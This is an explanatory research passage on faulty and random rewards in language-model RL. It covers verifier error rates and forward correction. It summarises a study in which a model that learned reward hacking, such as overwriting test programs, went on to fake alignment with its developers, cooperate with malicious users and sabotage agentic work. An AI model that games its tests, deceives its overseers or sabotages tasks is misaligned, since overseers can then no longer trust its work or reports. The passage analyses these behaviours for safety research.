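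Separate error rates for each question would not solve the problem. On question B, the verifier accepts half of the wrong responses and none of the right ones, so J is −0.5. The formula gives −1 to the six responses that match the label and +1 to the rest, so it rewards the six other wrong responses as much as the four right ones. And a developer who knew that the label for B was wrong could simply replace it.

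A related method, forward correction, needs only the false-negative rate. According to *Checking the Checkers*, it raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the verifier rejected right answers because of their format. Corrections gained less with real verifiers, 1.2 to 2.8 points in one study and up to 6.7 in another. On wrong labels drawn from the model's own errors, forward correction failed even when given the true error rates. Zhu and Kang also tried four other published changes to GRPO with half the labels wrong, but none did meaningfully better than ordinary GRPO, and only rechecking the labels worked.

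### "Any bad reward carries the same risk for wider behaviour"

Learning to cheat on one task can affect how a model behaves on others. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in some of the environments that Anthropic uses for its own models. The model learned to cheat. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals, pretend to share its developers' aims and attempt sabotage when working as a programming agent, although the training had rewarded none of these behaviors.

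Not all faulty rewards necessarily carry this risk, because the reward's inaccuracy doesn't seem to have caused the wider misconduct. In some runs, the researchers told the model during training that exploiting the reward was acceptable. The reward was just as faulty in those runs, and the model still learned to cheat, but the misconduct mostly didn't spread to other situations. The wider effect plausibly depends on training a model to do something it associates with wrongdoing.

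Random rewards can't consistently teach a model to cheat, so they shouldn't make it more deceptive or more willing to sabotage its work in the way that MacDiarmid and colleagues describe. This is an inference from how the reward works, and no published study seems to have tested it. The main studies of random rewards measured accuracy, mostly in mathematics.

Training on random rewards may not be harmless. Accuracy collapsed in some of the OLMo 2 runs, and a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests might weaken in the same way, since random rewards do nothing to preserve earlier safety training. If clipping strengthens habits that are already common, it might instead make a well-behaved model more consistent, but it could also strengthen common bad habits.

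The results on hacking also support only limited conclusions. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their model information about exploits and trained it in environments where those exploits worked, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training leads to the same outcome. What a model might learn also depends on the exploit. A faulty verifier could reward both overwriting a test program and opening an answer with "Certainly!", but the first resembles other kinds of sabotage, while the second has no obvious connection to deceit.

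A direct comparison would be to train copies of one model on the same programming tasks, with rewards based on exploitable tests, repaired tests or coin tosses, repeat each condition several times, and then evaluate every copy for deception and sabotage. The evaluations would have to include long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because MacDiarmid's model, after ordinary safety training in a chat format, behaved well in chat-like evaluations but still misbehaved in agentic ones. If learned cheating causes the wider misconduct, that misconduct should appear mainly in the copies that learned to exploit the tests. If any long period of training without useful feedback can erode good conduct, some of the coin-toss copies should get worse too, though probably in different ways from one run to the next.
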